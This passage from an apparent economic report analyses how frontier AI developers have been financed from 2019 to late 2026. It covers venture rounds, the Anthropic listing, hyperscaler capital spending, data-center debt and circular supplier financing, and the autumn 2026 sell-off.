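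None of these reviews reversed an investment, and their legal tests had little to do with whether developers could have raised the money elsewhere. Nadella testified that Microsoft had backed OpenAI when nobody else would. Microsoft had an interest in saying so, but no other investor is known to have offered OpenAI a comparable sum in 2019.

### Smaller developers and application companies

Several smaller model developers lost their leaders to the cloud companies in 2024. In March, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models. In June, Amazon hired the head of Adept, which was building AI agents. In August, Google rehired the founder of the chatbot company Character.AI in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

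The venture slump does not explain these departures well, because all three companies raised money in 2023, when AI funding was at its lowest. Inflection raised $1.3 billion, Adept $350 million and Character.AI $150 million. That was enough to train one or two generations of models, but the cost of staying at the frontier was more than doubling every year. Inflection's whole round would have paid for little more than one of the $1 billion training runs that Amodei described. Not every sale was a failure, either. MosaicML, which helped other companies train models, sold itself to the software company Databricks in 2023 for $1.3 billion, several times its previous valuation.

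Some application companies suffered more directly from the downturn. Olive AI, which automated administrative work for hospitals, raised $400 million at a $4 billion valuation in July 2021. It laid off about a third of its staff a year later and closed in October 2023. Jasper, which sold marketing software built on OpenAI's models, was hurt by competition from OpenAI instead. It raised $125 million in October 2022, but six weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did much of the same work for free. Jasper cut jobs the following summer.

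### Why the downturn spared frontier developers

One explanation is that frontier work was protected from swings in venture funding. Google and Meta paid for it with their own revenue, and Microsoft planned its largest investment while venture funding was falling. All three wanted AI for their existing businesses, and none had to return cash to limited partners. On this view, frontier developers could expect the same protection in another downturn.

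The other explanation is that frontier work was still cheap enough for a few companies to fund. Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Even several times that amount, to allow for experiments and salaries, would have been under 1 percent of the $113 billion in private AI investment in 2022. Microsoft earned a profit of $73 billion in the year to June 2022, so it could have lost the entire $10 billion it was about to commit to OpenAI and remained one of the world's most profitable companies.

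The evidence favors the second explanation, because the protection depended on the sums being small. Microsoft turned OpenAI down in 2017 when it thought the price was too high, and agreed in 2019 mainly because it feared falling behind Google. Anthropic had no such protection in 2022, because a single investor supplied most of its money and went bankrupt before the year ended. If Microsoft's board had agreed with Gates, or if Anthropic had raised money six months later, the downturn might have affected frontier developers quite differently.

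Frontier work now costs too much for a few companies to fund it as easily as before. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than three times what Microsoft committed to it between 2019 and 2023. Its March funding round was larger than all private AI investment in 2022. Even Amazon's share of that round would cover little more than a year of OpenAI's cash needs, so OpenAI now depends on a much wider group of investors.

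Google can still pay from its own revenue, and Anthropic now has large revenue too. But Anthropic has made larger commitments than any frontier developer had in 2022. Its unavoidable payments under computing contracts are about twice its cash on hand, even including the money from its November listing.

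## Private investment since 2024

Private AI investment grew by 45 percent in 2024, to $151.5 billion, and more than doubled in 2025, to $344.7 billion, according to Stanford HAI. Total venture funding rose by only 7 percent in 2024, according to PitchBook figures that KPMG publishes, and the first quarter of that year was the weakest since mid-2020. AI companies had lost funding after 2021 mainly because all start-ups did, but they recovered sooner than the others.

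Generative AI companies raised $170.9 billion in 2025, just under half of the total. Stanford HAI gives an increase of "over 200%" from 2024, but Kariuki's figure of $33.9 billion for 2024 would make it about 400 percent. Quid has probably moved companies into the category since that figure was published, because the total for 2024 hardly changed between editions. If the increase was only slightly over 200 percent, generative AI companies raised about $57 billion in 2024. Investment in all other AI companies grew to $173.8 billion in 2025, an increase of between 48 and 84 percent depending on which 2024 figure for generative AI is used.

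### More rounds and larger ones

Investors made more deals of every size in 2025, as Quid's counts show.

| Size of round | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 15 | 28 | +87% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 146 | 286 | +96% |
| $50 million to $100 million | 197 | 373 | +89% |
| Under $50 million | 2,951 | 4,464 | +51% |
| Undisclosed | 209 | 324 | +55% |
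| Total | 3,538 | 5,505 | +56% |

Among rounds with a known amount, the number grew slightly more than the average size:

(5,181 ÷ 3,329) × ($66.5 million ÷ $45.5 million) = 1.556 × 1.462 = 2.275.

The number of newly funded AI companies rose by 71 percent, to 3,499. The number of megarounds also recovered after falling in 2022. Quid counted 344 in 2025, compared with 294 in its first count for 2021.

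The counts allow a rough estimate of how much the 28 largest rounds raised. If every other round had been at the midpoint of its size class, the 28 would have raised about $97 billion, or 28 percent of the total. Their actual share must be higher, because most rounds under $50 million are far smaller than $25 million. If those small rounds averaged $10 million, the 28 largest raised about $164 billion, or nearly half the total.

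OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 and Anthropic raised $13 billion in September. Without those two rounds, the 2025 total would be $291.7 billion, still 93 percent more than investors put into all AI companies in 2024.

### The United States and other countries

American companies received 83 percent of the world's private AI investment in 2025 and accounted for 91 percent of the increase from 2024. The 2024 figures below are calculated from the growth rates that Stanford HAI reports.

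| Region | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $109.9 billion | $285.9 billion | +160% |
| China | $9.4 billion | $12.4 billion | +32% |
| Europe | $19.5 billion | $20.9 billion | +7% |
| Rest of the world | $12.7 billion | $25.5 billion | +100% |

Britain came third, with $5.9 billion, followed by France with $4.4 billion and Canada with $4.3 billion. The United States received 23 times as much investment as China but had only 12 times as many newly funded AI companies, 1,953 compared with 161 in China and 172 in Britain. Its lead was even larger in generative AI, where it received $163.6 billion, compared with $3.2 billion in Europe and $1.5 billion in China.

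Without the OpenAI and Anthropic rounds, the American total would be $232.9 billion, still 19 times China's. But the gap may be smaller than it appears, because Quid's figures leave out most of the state funding for Chinese AI.

The American share of the world's venture funding for start-ups of all kinds fell from 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to about two thirds in the second, according to Crunchbase figures (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun each raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter. DeepSeek's round was reportedly $7.4 billion, more than half of what Quid recorded for all Chinese AI companies in 2025.

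European start-ups raised $25 billion in the third quarter, their best quarter in four years, according to Crunchbase data reported in *AI startups drive Europe’s best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026). Three-fourths of the money went to AI. The French developer Mistral raised about $3.5 billion, the largest venture round ever for a European company. CB Insights has a higher European total of $31.5 billion, but it includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club.

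### Funding in 2026

Start-ups raised more in the first quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, and less in each quarter since. The three main data providers agree on this, though their totals differ because they count differently. The table covers all start-ups, not only AI companies.

| World venture funding | Crunchbase | PitchBook | CB Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $305 billion | $330.9 billion | about $291 billion |
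| Second quarter | $205 billion | – | about $220 billion |
| Third quarter | $159 billion | $170.9 billion | $187.2 billion |

The Crunchbase figures come from Riley and from International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The PitchBook figures come from KPMG and, for the third quarter, Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). The CB Insights figure for the third quarter comes from *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The CB Insights figures for the first two quarters are calculated from the nine-month total and growth rate in that article.

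Four American companies raised $188 billion in the first quarter, which is 57 percent of PitchBook's worldwide total and would be 62 percent of Crunchbase's. OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion, xAI $20 billion and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, $16 billion. Without these four, PitchBook's total falls to $142.9 billion. That is 12 percent more than in an average quarter of 2025, so other start-ups had a good quarter, though far from a record.

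Crunchbase counted $510 billion in start-up funding in the first half of 2026, more than the $440 billion for all of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic received 43 percent of it. The remaining $293 billion was well below the $375 billion that start-ups raised in the second half of 2021, the previous half-year record.

The third-quarter decline is also due to one company, Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in May. Crunchbase reports that world venture funding fell by 25 percent, which implies that it has revised its second-quarter total up to about $212 billion. Without Anthropic's round, funding rose by about 8 percent, from $147 billion to $159 billion. North American funding fell by 35 percent, but excluding that round it rose by about a fifth.

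According to CB Insights, AI companies raised $495.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic received $227 billion of that. The remaining $268.5 billion is about 50 percent more than all AI companies, including those two, raised in the same months of 2025.

### Concentration

The share of venture money that goes to companies worth at least $1 billion is one way to measure concentration. The next table shows this share, calculated from PitchBook data published by KPMG, and how much went to companies raising venture money for the first time, most of them young. Both columns cover start-ups of all kinds.

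| | All venture funding | To companies worth $1 billion or more | To companies raising for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $754.1 billion | 36% | 9% |
| 2022 | $529.7 billion | 26% | 11% |
| 2023 | $367.9 billion | 25% | 12% |
| 2024 | $391.9 billion | 30% | 10% |
| 2025 | $510.3 billion | 41% | 11% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $330.9 billion | 77% | 4% |

The downturn had made the market less concentrated, because large companies were the first to stop raising money. By 2025 concentration had passed its 2021 level, and in early 2026 it nearly doubled. Even without the four largest rounds, companies worth $1 billion or more would have received 46 percent of the first quarter's funding.

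First-time companies received a much smaller share of funding in early 2026, but the $14.6 billion they raised in the quarter was slightly more than their quarterly average for 2025. This is some evidence that the giant rounds are not depriving new companies of capital. The money for those rounds came largely from technology companies and sovereign wealth funds, which would not otherwise have bought shares in thousands of small start-ups. However, the first-time total is an imperfect measure of funding for small companies because it can include very large rounds. In July 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer founded by former OpenAI researchers, raised a $2 billion seed round, 3.5 percent of all first-time funding that year.

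The number of deals is more concerning. CB Insights found 8,200 AI deals in the first nine months of 2026, 21 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025, while deals across all sectors fell by 18 percent. Some of this decline will probably disappear as CB Insights adds small rounds that were reported late. The average deal size more than doubled, from $23 million in 2025 to $49.8 million, but the median rose only from $3 million to $3.4 million, so a typical start-up raises about as much as before.

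An increase in very large rounds does not necessarily mean that funding is more concentrated. According to International Business Times, a record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion in the third quarter, up from 16 in the second, but the share of all funding going to such companies fell from 53 percent to about a third. Half of all the capital went to companies less than five years old.

### Companies last priced in 2021

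Many companies that raised money during the 2021 boom have not recovered with the market. PitchBook found that shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 sell on Forge, a platform for trading shares in private companies, at a median of 59.1 percent below the price implied by their last funding round (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). The median discount is 54.1 percent for companies last priced in 2022 and 4.7 percent for those last priced in 2025, and there is none for companies that raised money in 2026.

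Dina concludes that the market prices companies by the year of their last funding round instead of by their business, so two companies with the same revenue can sell at different prices. PitchBook attributes this to buyers lacking a recent price to go by and having few rights to information about the company. Selection probably matters at least as much. Companies that were doing well had good reason to raise money again after 2021 at a higher price, and those that did no longer count as 2021 companies. The remaining group includes many that could not find investors on acceptable terms. The bank Capital One bought Brex, a financial technology company, for $5.2 billion, less than half its peak valuation.

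AI companies raise money at higher valuations than other start-ups. Those raising money in 2026 had a median valuation 2.2 times that of their previous round, compared with 1.6 times for other start-ups. Investors value AI companies at about twice as much as others at Series A, and 6.6 times as much at Series D and later. The later-stage gap is partly due to size, since AI companies at that stage now include some of the largest private businesses ever.

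### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $852 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose faster, from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026.

A higher valuation makes money cheaper for the company that raises it. Anthropic gave up just under 7 percent of its shares for $65 billion in May 2026. Had the company still been worth $183 billion before the round, the same money would have cost

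$65 billion ÷ ($183 billion + $65 billion) = 26 percent.

Few founders would sell a quarter of their company in one round, so Anthropic would probably have raised much less if its valuation had not risen. Falling valuations would likewise reduce how much developers can raise, so those that plan to keep raising large sums depend on investors' optimism.

SpaceX's $250 billion purchase of xAI made up 60 percent of the value of all venture-backed exits in the first quarter of 2026, according to KPMG. Without it, exits came to $163.5 billion, slightly less than in the previous quarter. Elon Musk ran both companies, so the price is weaker evidence of xAI's value than a price paid by an independent buyer would have been.

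OpenAI's latest round has gone less well. In September 2026 it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. AI shares then fell, and some investors reduced their commitments, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). By the end of October OpenAI had lowered its target to about $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including MGX, were likely to contribute the most, and OpenAI would get an option to lease computing capacity there.

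OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by early November, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the round was still incomplete on December 1. The lower valuation makes little difference to OpenAI, which would sell 1.6 percent of the company for $20 billion instead of 1.4 percent. The missing $10 billion matters more, as it equals almost three months of the cash that OpenAI expects to use up in 2026. Still, OpenAI can seek $20 billion at a valuation 47 percent above its previous one, which puts it in a much stronger position than most start-ups were in during 2022.

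### Stock market listings

As of December 2026, Anthropic is publicly listed, xAI is owned by the listed company SpaceX, and OpenAI is still private. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed before Anthropic and SpaceX, selling shares in Hong Kong in the first quarter of the year, according to KPMG. By then, the conflict in the Middle East had stopped almost all new listings in the United States. KPMG expected the pause to continue unless the fighting eased, but SpaceX listed in June.

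Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially for listings at about the same time, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026). A confidential filing lets the regulator review a company's documents before investors and competitors see them. Anthropic made its filing public on October 26 and began trading on November 19. Its shares were priced at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026). American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

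The offering raised more than the record $81.3 billion first reported. Banks that manage a listing usually sell up to 15 percent more shares than the company has offered. They then buy the extra shares back in the market if the price falls, which supports it, or from the company at the offer price if it rises. EconoTimes reported that the banks bought all 147 million extra shares from Anthropic. At $83 each, those shares brought in another $12.2 billion before fees.

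OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Altman told Garfinkle in a September interview that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that the markets were not the reason for the delay. The timing supports this, because Altman spoke three weeks before the Nasdaq reached its record high. The sell-off that followed may still have made an early listing less attractive.

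### What a listing changes for a developer

A listing lets a developer raise money from almost anyone. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its offering for individual investors. That is as much as $16 billion, about five times what OpenAI raised from individuals in its March round. Index funds that follow the S&P 500 will also have to buy Anthropic's shares if the index admits it. A listed company can also sell more shares at short notice, whereas OpenAI has spent months negotiating with a small group of investors.

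In return, a listed company must publish its accounts every quarter and describe the main risks to its business. Before October 2026, outsiders knew about Anthropic's finances mostly from leaks and the company's own announcements. In its filing, Anthropic disclosed an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter and said revenue growth would slow, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026) reported.

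The filing also covers risks from the technology itself. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the customer using it, and that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with such agents. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) quotes a further warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders can sue over one they left out. The warnings therefore show what Anthropic considers possible, but not how likely it thinks each risk is. Securities law also protects investors, not the public, so a company has to disclose a safety problem under it only if the problem matters to shareholders.

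A listed developer's value changes every trading day. Anthropic lost about $260 billion in value between the open and close of its first trading day, more than a quarter of its May valuation. This did not affect the company's cash, but a lasting fall would reduce the money it could raise from new shares and the value of the shares it gives employees as pay. Staying private offers only limited protection, since investors cut their commitments to OpenAI during the October sell-off. It may matter more that Anthropic had already raised its money when prices next fell, while OpenAI was still raising.

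Listings will also distort the statistics on private investment. OpenAI and Anthropic received 46 percent of the AI venture funding that CB Insights counted in the first nine months of 2026. If both go public by mid-2027, private AI funding could fall by almost half from its 2026 level, even if every other company raises the same amount and the two developers can raise money as easily as before.

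## Cloud spending, debt and supplier finance

Funding rounds no longer show how much money is going into frontier AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, more than twice what private investors put into all AI companies in 2025. Borrowing has also overtaken venture funding. According to Federal Reserve figures in Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (2026), companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026. AI companies raised $495.5 billion of venture capital in the first nine months of the year. These amounts overlap because borrowed money pays for some data centers, and AI developers spend much of their venture capital on renting data centers.

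When venture funding fell sharply in 2022, the largest technology companies could keep paying for frontier AI from their profits. Several of them now spend more than their businesses bring in, so their ability to keep investing through a similar downturn depends partly on lenders.

### Capital expenditure and free cash flow

The four largest spenders laid out about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives their latest spending plans.

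| Company | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| Total | up to $740 billion |

The planned increase of about $330 billion nearly equals all private AI investment in 2025. Some of the money is for things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the figure also excludes spending by smaller cloud companies. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related capital expenditure will be $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031.

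Free cash flow, the cash that a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the European Central Bank (ECB) found the same for most American hyperscalers this year.

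A company can have negative free cash flow and still report a large profit. If it buys $100 billion of servers and expects them to last five years, accounting rules spread the cost, so the purchase reduces profit by only $20 billion in the first year. But the company has already spent the full $100 billion, and it must cover any shortfall by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling shares. The remaining $80 billion reduces its profits over the next four years, and further purchases reduce them more.

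Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had also committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

The Federal Reserve found that seven companies had over $1 trillion in leases that had not yet started, and another $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered, and a residual value guarantee obliges a company to compensate an owner or lender if an asset ends up worth less than an agreed amount. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the ECB's total is higher, at more than $4 trillion. The ECB also counts Anthropic,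 whose computing contracts of at least $630 billion could explain much of the difference.

These totals overstate the burden in a few ways. The companies will probably never have to pay some of the guarantees. The Federal Reserve also counts distant payments at their full amount, although at 6 percent interest a payment of $1 billion due in 20 years is worth only

$1 billion ÷ 1.06^20 = $312 million

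today. Adding up a whole chain of companies can also count the same data center twice. If Anthropic promises to rent computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company promises to lease the building, both promises may appear in the ECB's figure. Even so, the commitments are several times the $800 billion of ordinary debt that the Federal Reserve's seven companies should have by the end of the year.

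### Bonds, private credit and separate owners

The simplest way to borrow is to sell corporate bonds, which the company repays from its general income. In 2023, advanced computing accounted for less than 6 percent of the bonds issued by financially strong American companies outside the financial sector. Its share rose to about 31 percent in 2026. Publicly traded debt tied to advanced computing now exceeds $1.1 trillion. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and disclose less than bond issuers do, have also made large loans that the Federal Reserve could not fully count.

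A technology company can also have another entity borrow the money to build a data center, as Meta did for its $27 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80 percent of a joint venture that owns the site, and Meta kept the rest. The venture sold bonds to pay for construction. Meta rents the finished data center, and its rent pays the bondholders. At the bonds' yield of 6.58 percent, interest on $27 billion is about $1.8 billion a year.

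The bonds do not appear among Meta's debts, even though Meta's payments support them. Under American accounting rules, a company does not record a lease as a liability until it starts using the asset. The first lease for Hyperion runs for only four years, but Meta also gave investors a capped guarantee of the site's value in case Meta leaves. The arrangement gives Meta flexibility, but Meta pays more than it would on its own ordinary bonds.

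Developers without Meta's credit rating can use the same method. A small data center company signs a long lease with a hyperscaler, and lenders are willing to finance the company because its tenant is financially strong. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (investment funds that lend mainly to smaller firms) buy the riskier parts of this debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that such arrangements can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides."

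The ECB sees several similarities with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, including debts kept off companies' balance sheets and loans that outlast the assets they paid for. A 20-year loan may be reasonable for a building, but the chips inside will probably be obsolete long before the loan is repaid. In December 2007, the bank Citigroup took $49 billion of assets back onto its balance sheet from vehicles it had set up. The ECB expects something similar to happen more slowly if technology companies' earnings disappoint, with more and more of the debt behind the AI build-out appearing on those companies' own balance sheets.

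### Following one supplier's money

Suppliers of chips and computing also invest in their customers, as Microsoft and Amazon did on a smaller scale before 2024. Amazon and Nvidia, which sell OpenAI computing and chips, agreed to provide $80 billion of its $122 billion funding round, or about two thirds.

Some, but not all, of the money Nvidia invests in OpenAI can return to Nvidia through chip sales. Nvidia contributed $30 billion to OpenAI's funding round. As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI spends all of it on renting a new data center from a cloud company for five years. The data center costs the cloud company $20 billion, of which $12 billion pays for Nvidia chips.

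| Payment | Amount | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys new OpenAI shares | $30 billion | Starts it |
| Lenders and the cloud company's shareholders pay for the data center | $20 billion | Brings in outside money |
| The cloud company buys chips from Nvidia | $12 billion | Returns to the investor |
| The cloud company pays builders and equipment makers | $8 billion | Leaves the loop |
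| OpenAI pays rent over five years | $30 billion | Repays lenders and covers running costs |

Nvidia gets $12 billion back as revenue soon after investing, while OpenAI pays most of its rent later. Lenders and shareholders provide the money in the meantime. If the chips cost Nvidia $3 billion to make, its $9 billion profit on them reduces the net cost of its stake in OpenAI to $21 billion. As with the cloud companies' deals, Nvidia gains this discount only if it could not have sold the chips to another buyer.

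The $30 billion runs out after five years. OpenAI can then keep renting the data center only if its customers pay enough or investors give it more money. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue covered only about 38 percent of its spending. That share measures demand better than Nvidia's sales do, because sales figures don't show whether the money came from paying users or from Nvidia itself. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly warns that circular financing makes it hard to gauge underlying demand.

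Alphabet and Amazon have also recorded income from increases in the value of their Anthropic shares, although these gains bring in no cash. If Anthropic's value falls, their reported profits will fall under the same accounting rules.

Chipmakers take a further risk when they guarantee the resale value of chips that customers use as collateral for loans. According to a summary of the Federal Reserve's report by the Chinese financial news service Yicai (2026), investments from chip designers and hyperscalers often accompany these loans, leaving the investors more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets show. For example, if a chipmaker guarantees that a $40,000 chip will be worth $16,000 after three years, and a glut of used chips pushes the price down to $6,000, the chipmaker owes the lender up to $10,000 per chip. The glut has probably also hurt its sales of new chips.

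### How a shock would spread

A shock could start with falling share prices or with an AI developer missing its revenue target. Lower share prices reduce how much a company can raise by selling new shares, and they make lenders more cautious because there is less shareholders' money to absorb losses before lenders lose any themselves. A missed revenue target makes lenders doubt more directly whether the developer can pay its rent. In both cases, data center owners would find it harder to borrow.

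The effect of a higher interest rate depends on how long the loan lasts. A borrower that repays in equal yearly installments pays

annual payment = D × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where D is the amount borrowed, r the interest rate and n the number of years. A company that borrows $8 billion for five years to buy chips pays $1.95 billion a year at 7 percent and $2.11 billion at 10 percent, an increase of 8 percent. For a 20-year loan on buildings and power equipment, the same rise in interest rates increases payments by 24 percent. Dearer credit would therefore make computing more expensive, but it would not by itself make most of it unaffordable.

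A cut in lending would do more damage. If lenders cover 80 percent of a data center's cost, a company with $2 billion of its own can build one for $10 billion. If they cover only 60 percent, the same $2 billion pays for a $5 billion data center. The company must then halve its plans or raise twice as much from shareholders, who are probably less enthusiastic too.

Companies with weak credit and a single tenant would cancel projects first. The AI developers renting from them would then get less new computing power than planned, and Nvidia would get fewer orders. Lower profits would leave Nvidia with less money to invest in its customers, which would reduce orders again. But cancelled projects would also free up chips, grid connections and construction crews, so a developer with plenty of cash might expand more cheaply.

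### What would stop and what would remain

New orders can stop within weeks, and unsigned loans and construction that has not begun can be cancelled just as quickly. Conditional investments are also vulnerable, including $35 billion of Amazon's promised investment in OpenAI.

Signed contracts last longer, but they are not perfectly secure. A take-or-pay clause, like those covering most of Anthropic's computing commitments, is worth little to a supplier if the customer runs out of money. The parties can also dispute or renegotiate a contract. In September 2026, Oracle invoked a clause covering events beyond its control to try to delay payments on a planned data center in New Mexico, whose developer was a unit of Blue Owl.

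Chips that are already running would mostly stay on, because their owner has paid for them and the remaining costs are low. Take a chip that cost $40,000 and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a full year of electricity costs

1.5 × 8,760 hours × $0.08 = about $1,050.

The owner of an AI chip has reason to keep renting it out as long as the rent covers electricity, staff and repairs, even if it never recovers the purchase price. If the owner goes bankrupt, its lenders have the same incentive. A financing crisis would therefore slow the growth of computing power well before it reduced the amount in use. Some developers could still lose access if they could no longer pay their bills, and richer competitors could then rent the chips.

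On November 5, 2026, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the data center capacity that the United States expects to add in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

### The sell-off of October to December 2026

AI shares began to fall in October and had not recovered by early December. Chipmakers' shares fell the most. The PHLX semiconductor index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

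| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 5 | The Nasdaq Composite falls 5.5% and the S&P 500 falls 4.4% |
| November 12 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigns over a personal scandal |
| November 16 to 20 | The Nasdaq falls 10%, its worst week since 2020, and Nvidia falls 23% |
| November 23 | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang, and its shares rise sharply |
| December 4 | The Nasdaq falls nearly 2%, Nvidia 7.4% and the chipmaker AMD about 7% |

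The first row comes from *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) and the last from *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (EconoTimes, 2026). In between, the Nasdaq swung sharply but made little lasting gain or loss. It closed at 24,315 on November 5 and 24,187 on December 4, about 12 percent below its October record both times.

The midterm elections set off the fall in tech stocks on November 5. Two days earlier, voters had rejected data centers by large margins, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026). Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow construction, and shares of companies that depend on it fell furthest. AMD lost 15 percent during the day and CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, lost 12 percent. Three smaller data center companies, Applied Digital, Cipher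 Digital and IREN, each lost more than 14 percent.

Huang's resignation and later return partly explain the fall and rebound in Nvidia's shares. But chip shares had already dropped by more than 10 percent in October, before the election and the scandal.

High borrowing costs are a more likely underlying cause. AI shares had swung for months on worries that expensive borrowing would slow data center construction, according to Seattle DJC's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks* (2026). By mid-November the yield on ten-year American government bonds was close to 5 percent, and the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates. Rising rates had also started the venture slump of 2022, but the hyperscalers relied much less on borrowing then.

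The credit market had become more selective by early November. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record on October 8, at $261,000 a year for $10 million of debt, and the cost for CoreWeave's debt reached a record on November 5. Hyperscalers' bonds had also underperformed other corporate bonds. But according to Yicai's summary, the extra interest that financially strong companies as a whole paid over the government had hardly changed by late October, and for weaker companies it had risen only slightly. Business development companies were in worse shape. Investors were withdrawing more money than they put in, and some funds were limiting withdrawals. These companies hold some of the riskiest data center debt, so the next projects that need such loans may have trouble getting them.

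Nvidia, which has invested in its customers and backed their loans, now also says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support. Its results do not yet reflect any slowdown. On November 17 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, but customers had agreed to most of those purchases before the sell-off.

In December it was too early to tell whether the hyperscalers would spend less. They usually revise their plans when they publish quarterly results. The October results came before the worst of the sell-off, and the next ones are due in late January. The hyperscalers had almost completed their planned spending for 2026, so a cut would mainly affect 2027 and later.

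Private funding had changed more visibly. OpenAI had cut the target for its new funding round by a third and still had not completed the round by December 1. Anthropic, by contrast, completed its record listing during the Nasdaq's worst week in six years. Its shares closed higher on November 25 while those of AI infrastructure companies kept falling (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). Investors in these weeks seem to have doubted the companies that pay for data centers more than they doubted AI itself, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

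### Bubble or justified build-out

Economists use "bubble" more narrowly than newspapers do. Wang and Chen divide an asset's price P into a fundamental value F, which depends on the cash the asset should earn, and a bubble B:

P = F + B

The bubble part of a share's price pays nothing, so investors will hold it only if they expect to sell it for more. If a share costs $100, including a $20 bubble, and investors require a 10 percent annual return, they must expect the bubble part to reach $22 after one year and about $39 after seven. Once they stop expecting the next buyer to pay that much, the bubble collapses. Nobody can observe a share's fundamental value directly, so an apparent bubble may only mean that the observer has underestimated future earnings.

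The case that AI is in a bubble rests mainly on how much the new data centers must earn. Suppose the $740 billion of capital expenditure planned for 2026 buys assets that last six years on average, and investors want 10 percent a year. The payment formula for loans gives

$740 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10^−6) = $170 billion a year

for six years, after running costs. The spending of 2027 would need its own return on top of that. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, comes to about $46 billion, and computing costs took nearly half of it. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the hyperscalers also earn money from other cloud customers and from advertising that AI improves. It does show why the build-out needs AI revenue to keep growing very quickly.

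Competition could prevent that even if AI use keeps growing. The ECB warns that cheaper models could undermine the earnings investors expect, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). The buildup of debt is further evidence of a bubble. When the Federal Reserve surveyed 23 banks, investment funds and other market participants in September and October, 87 percent named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the spring.

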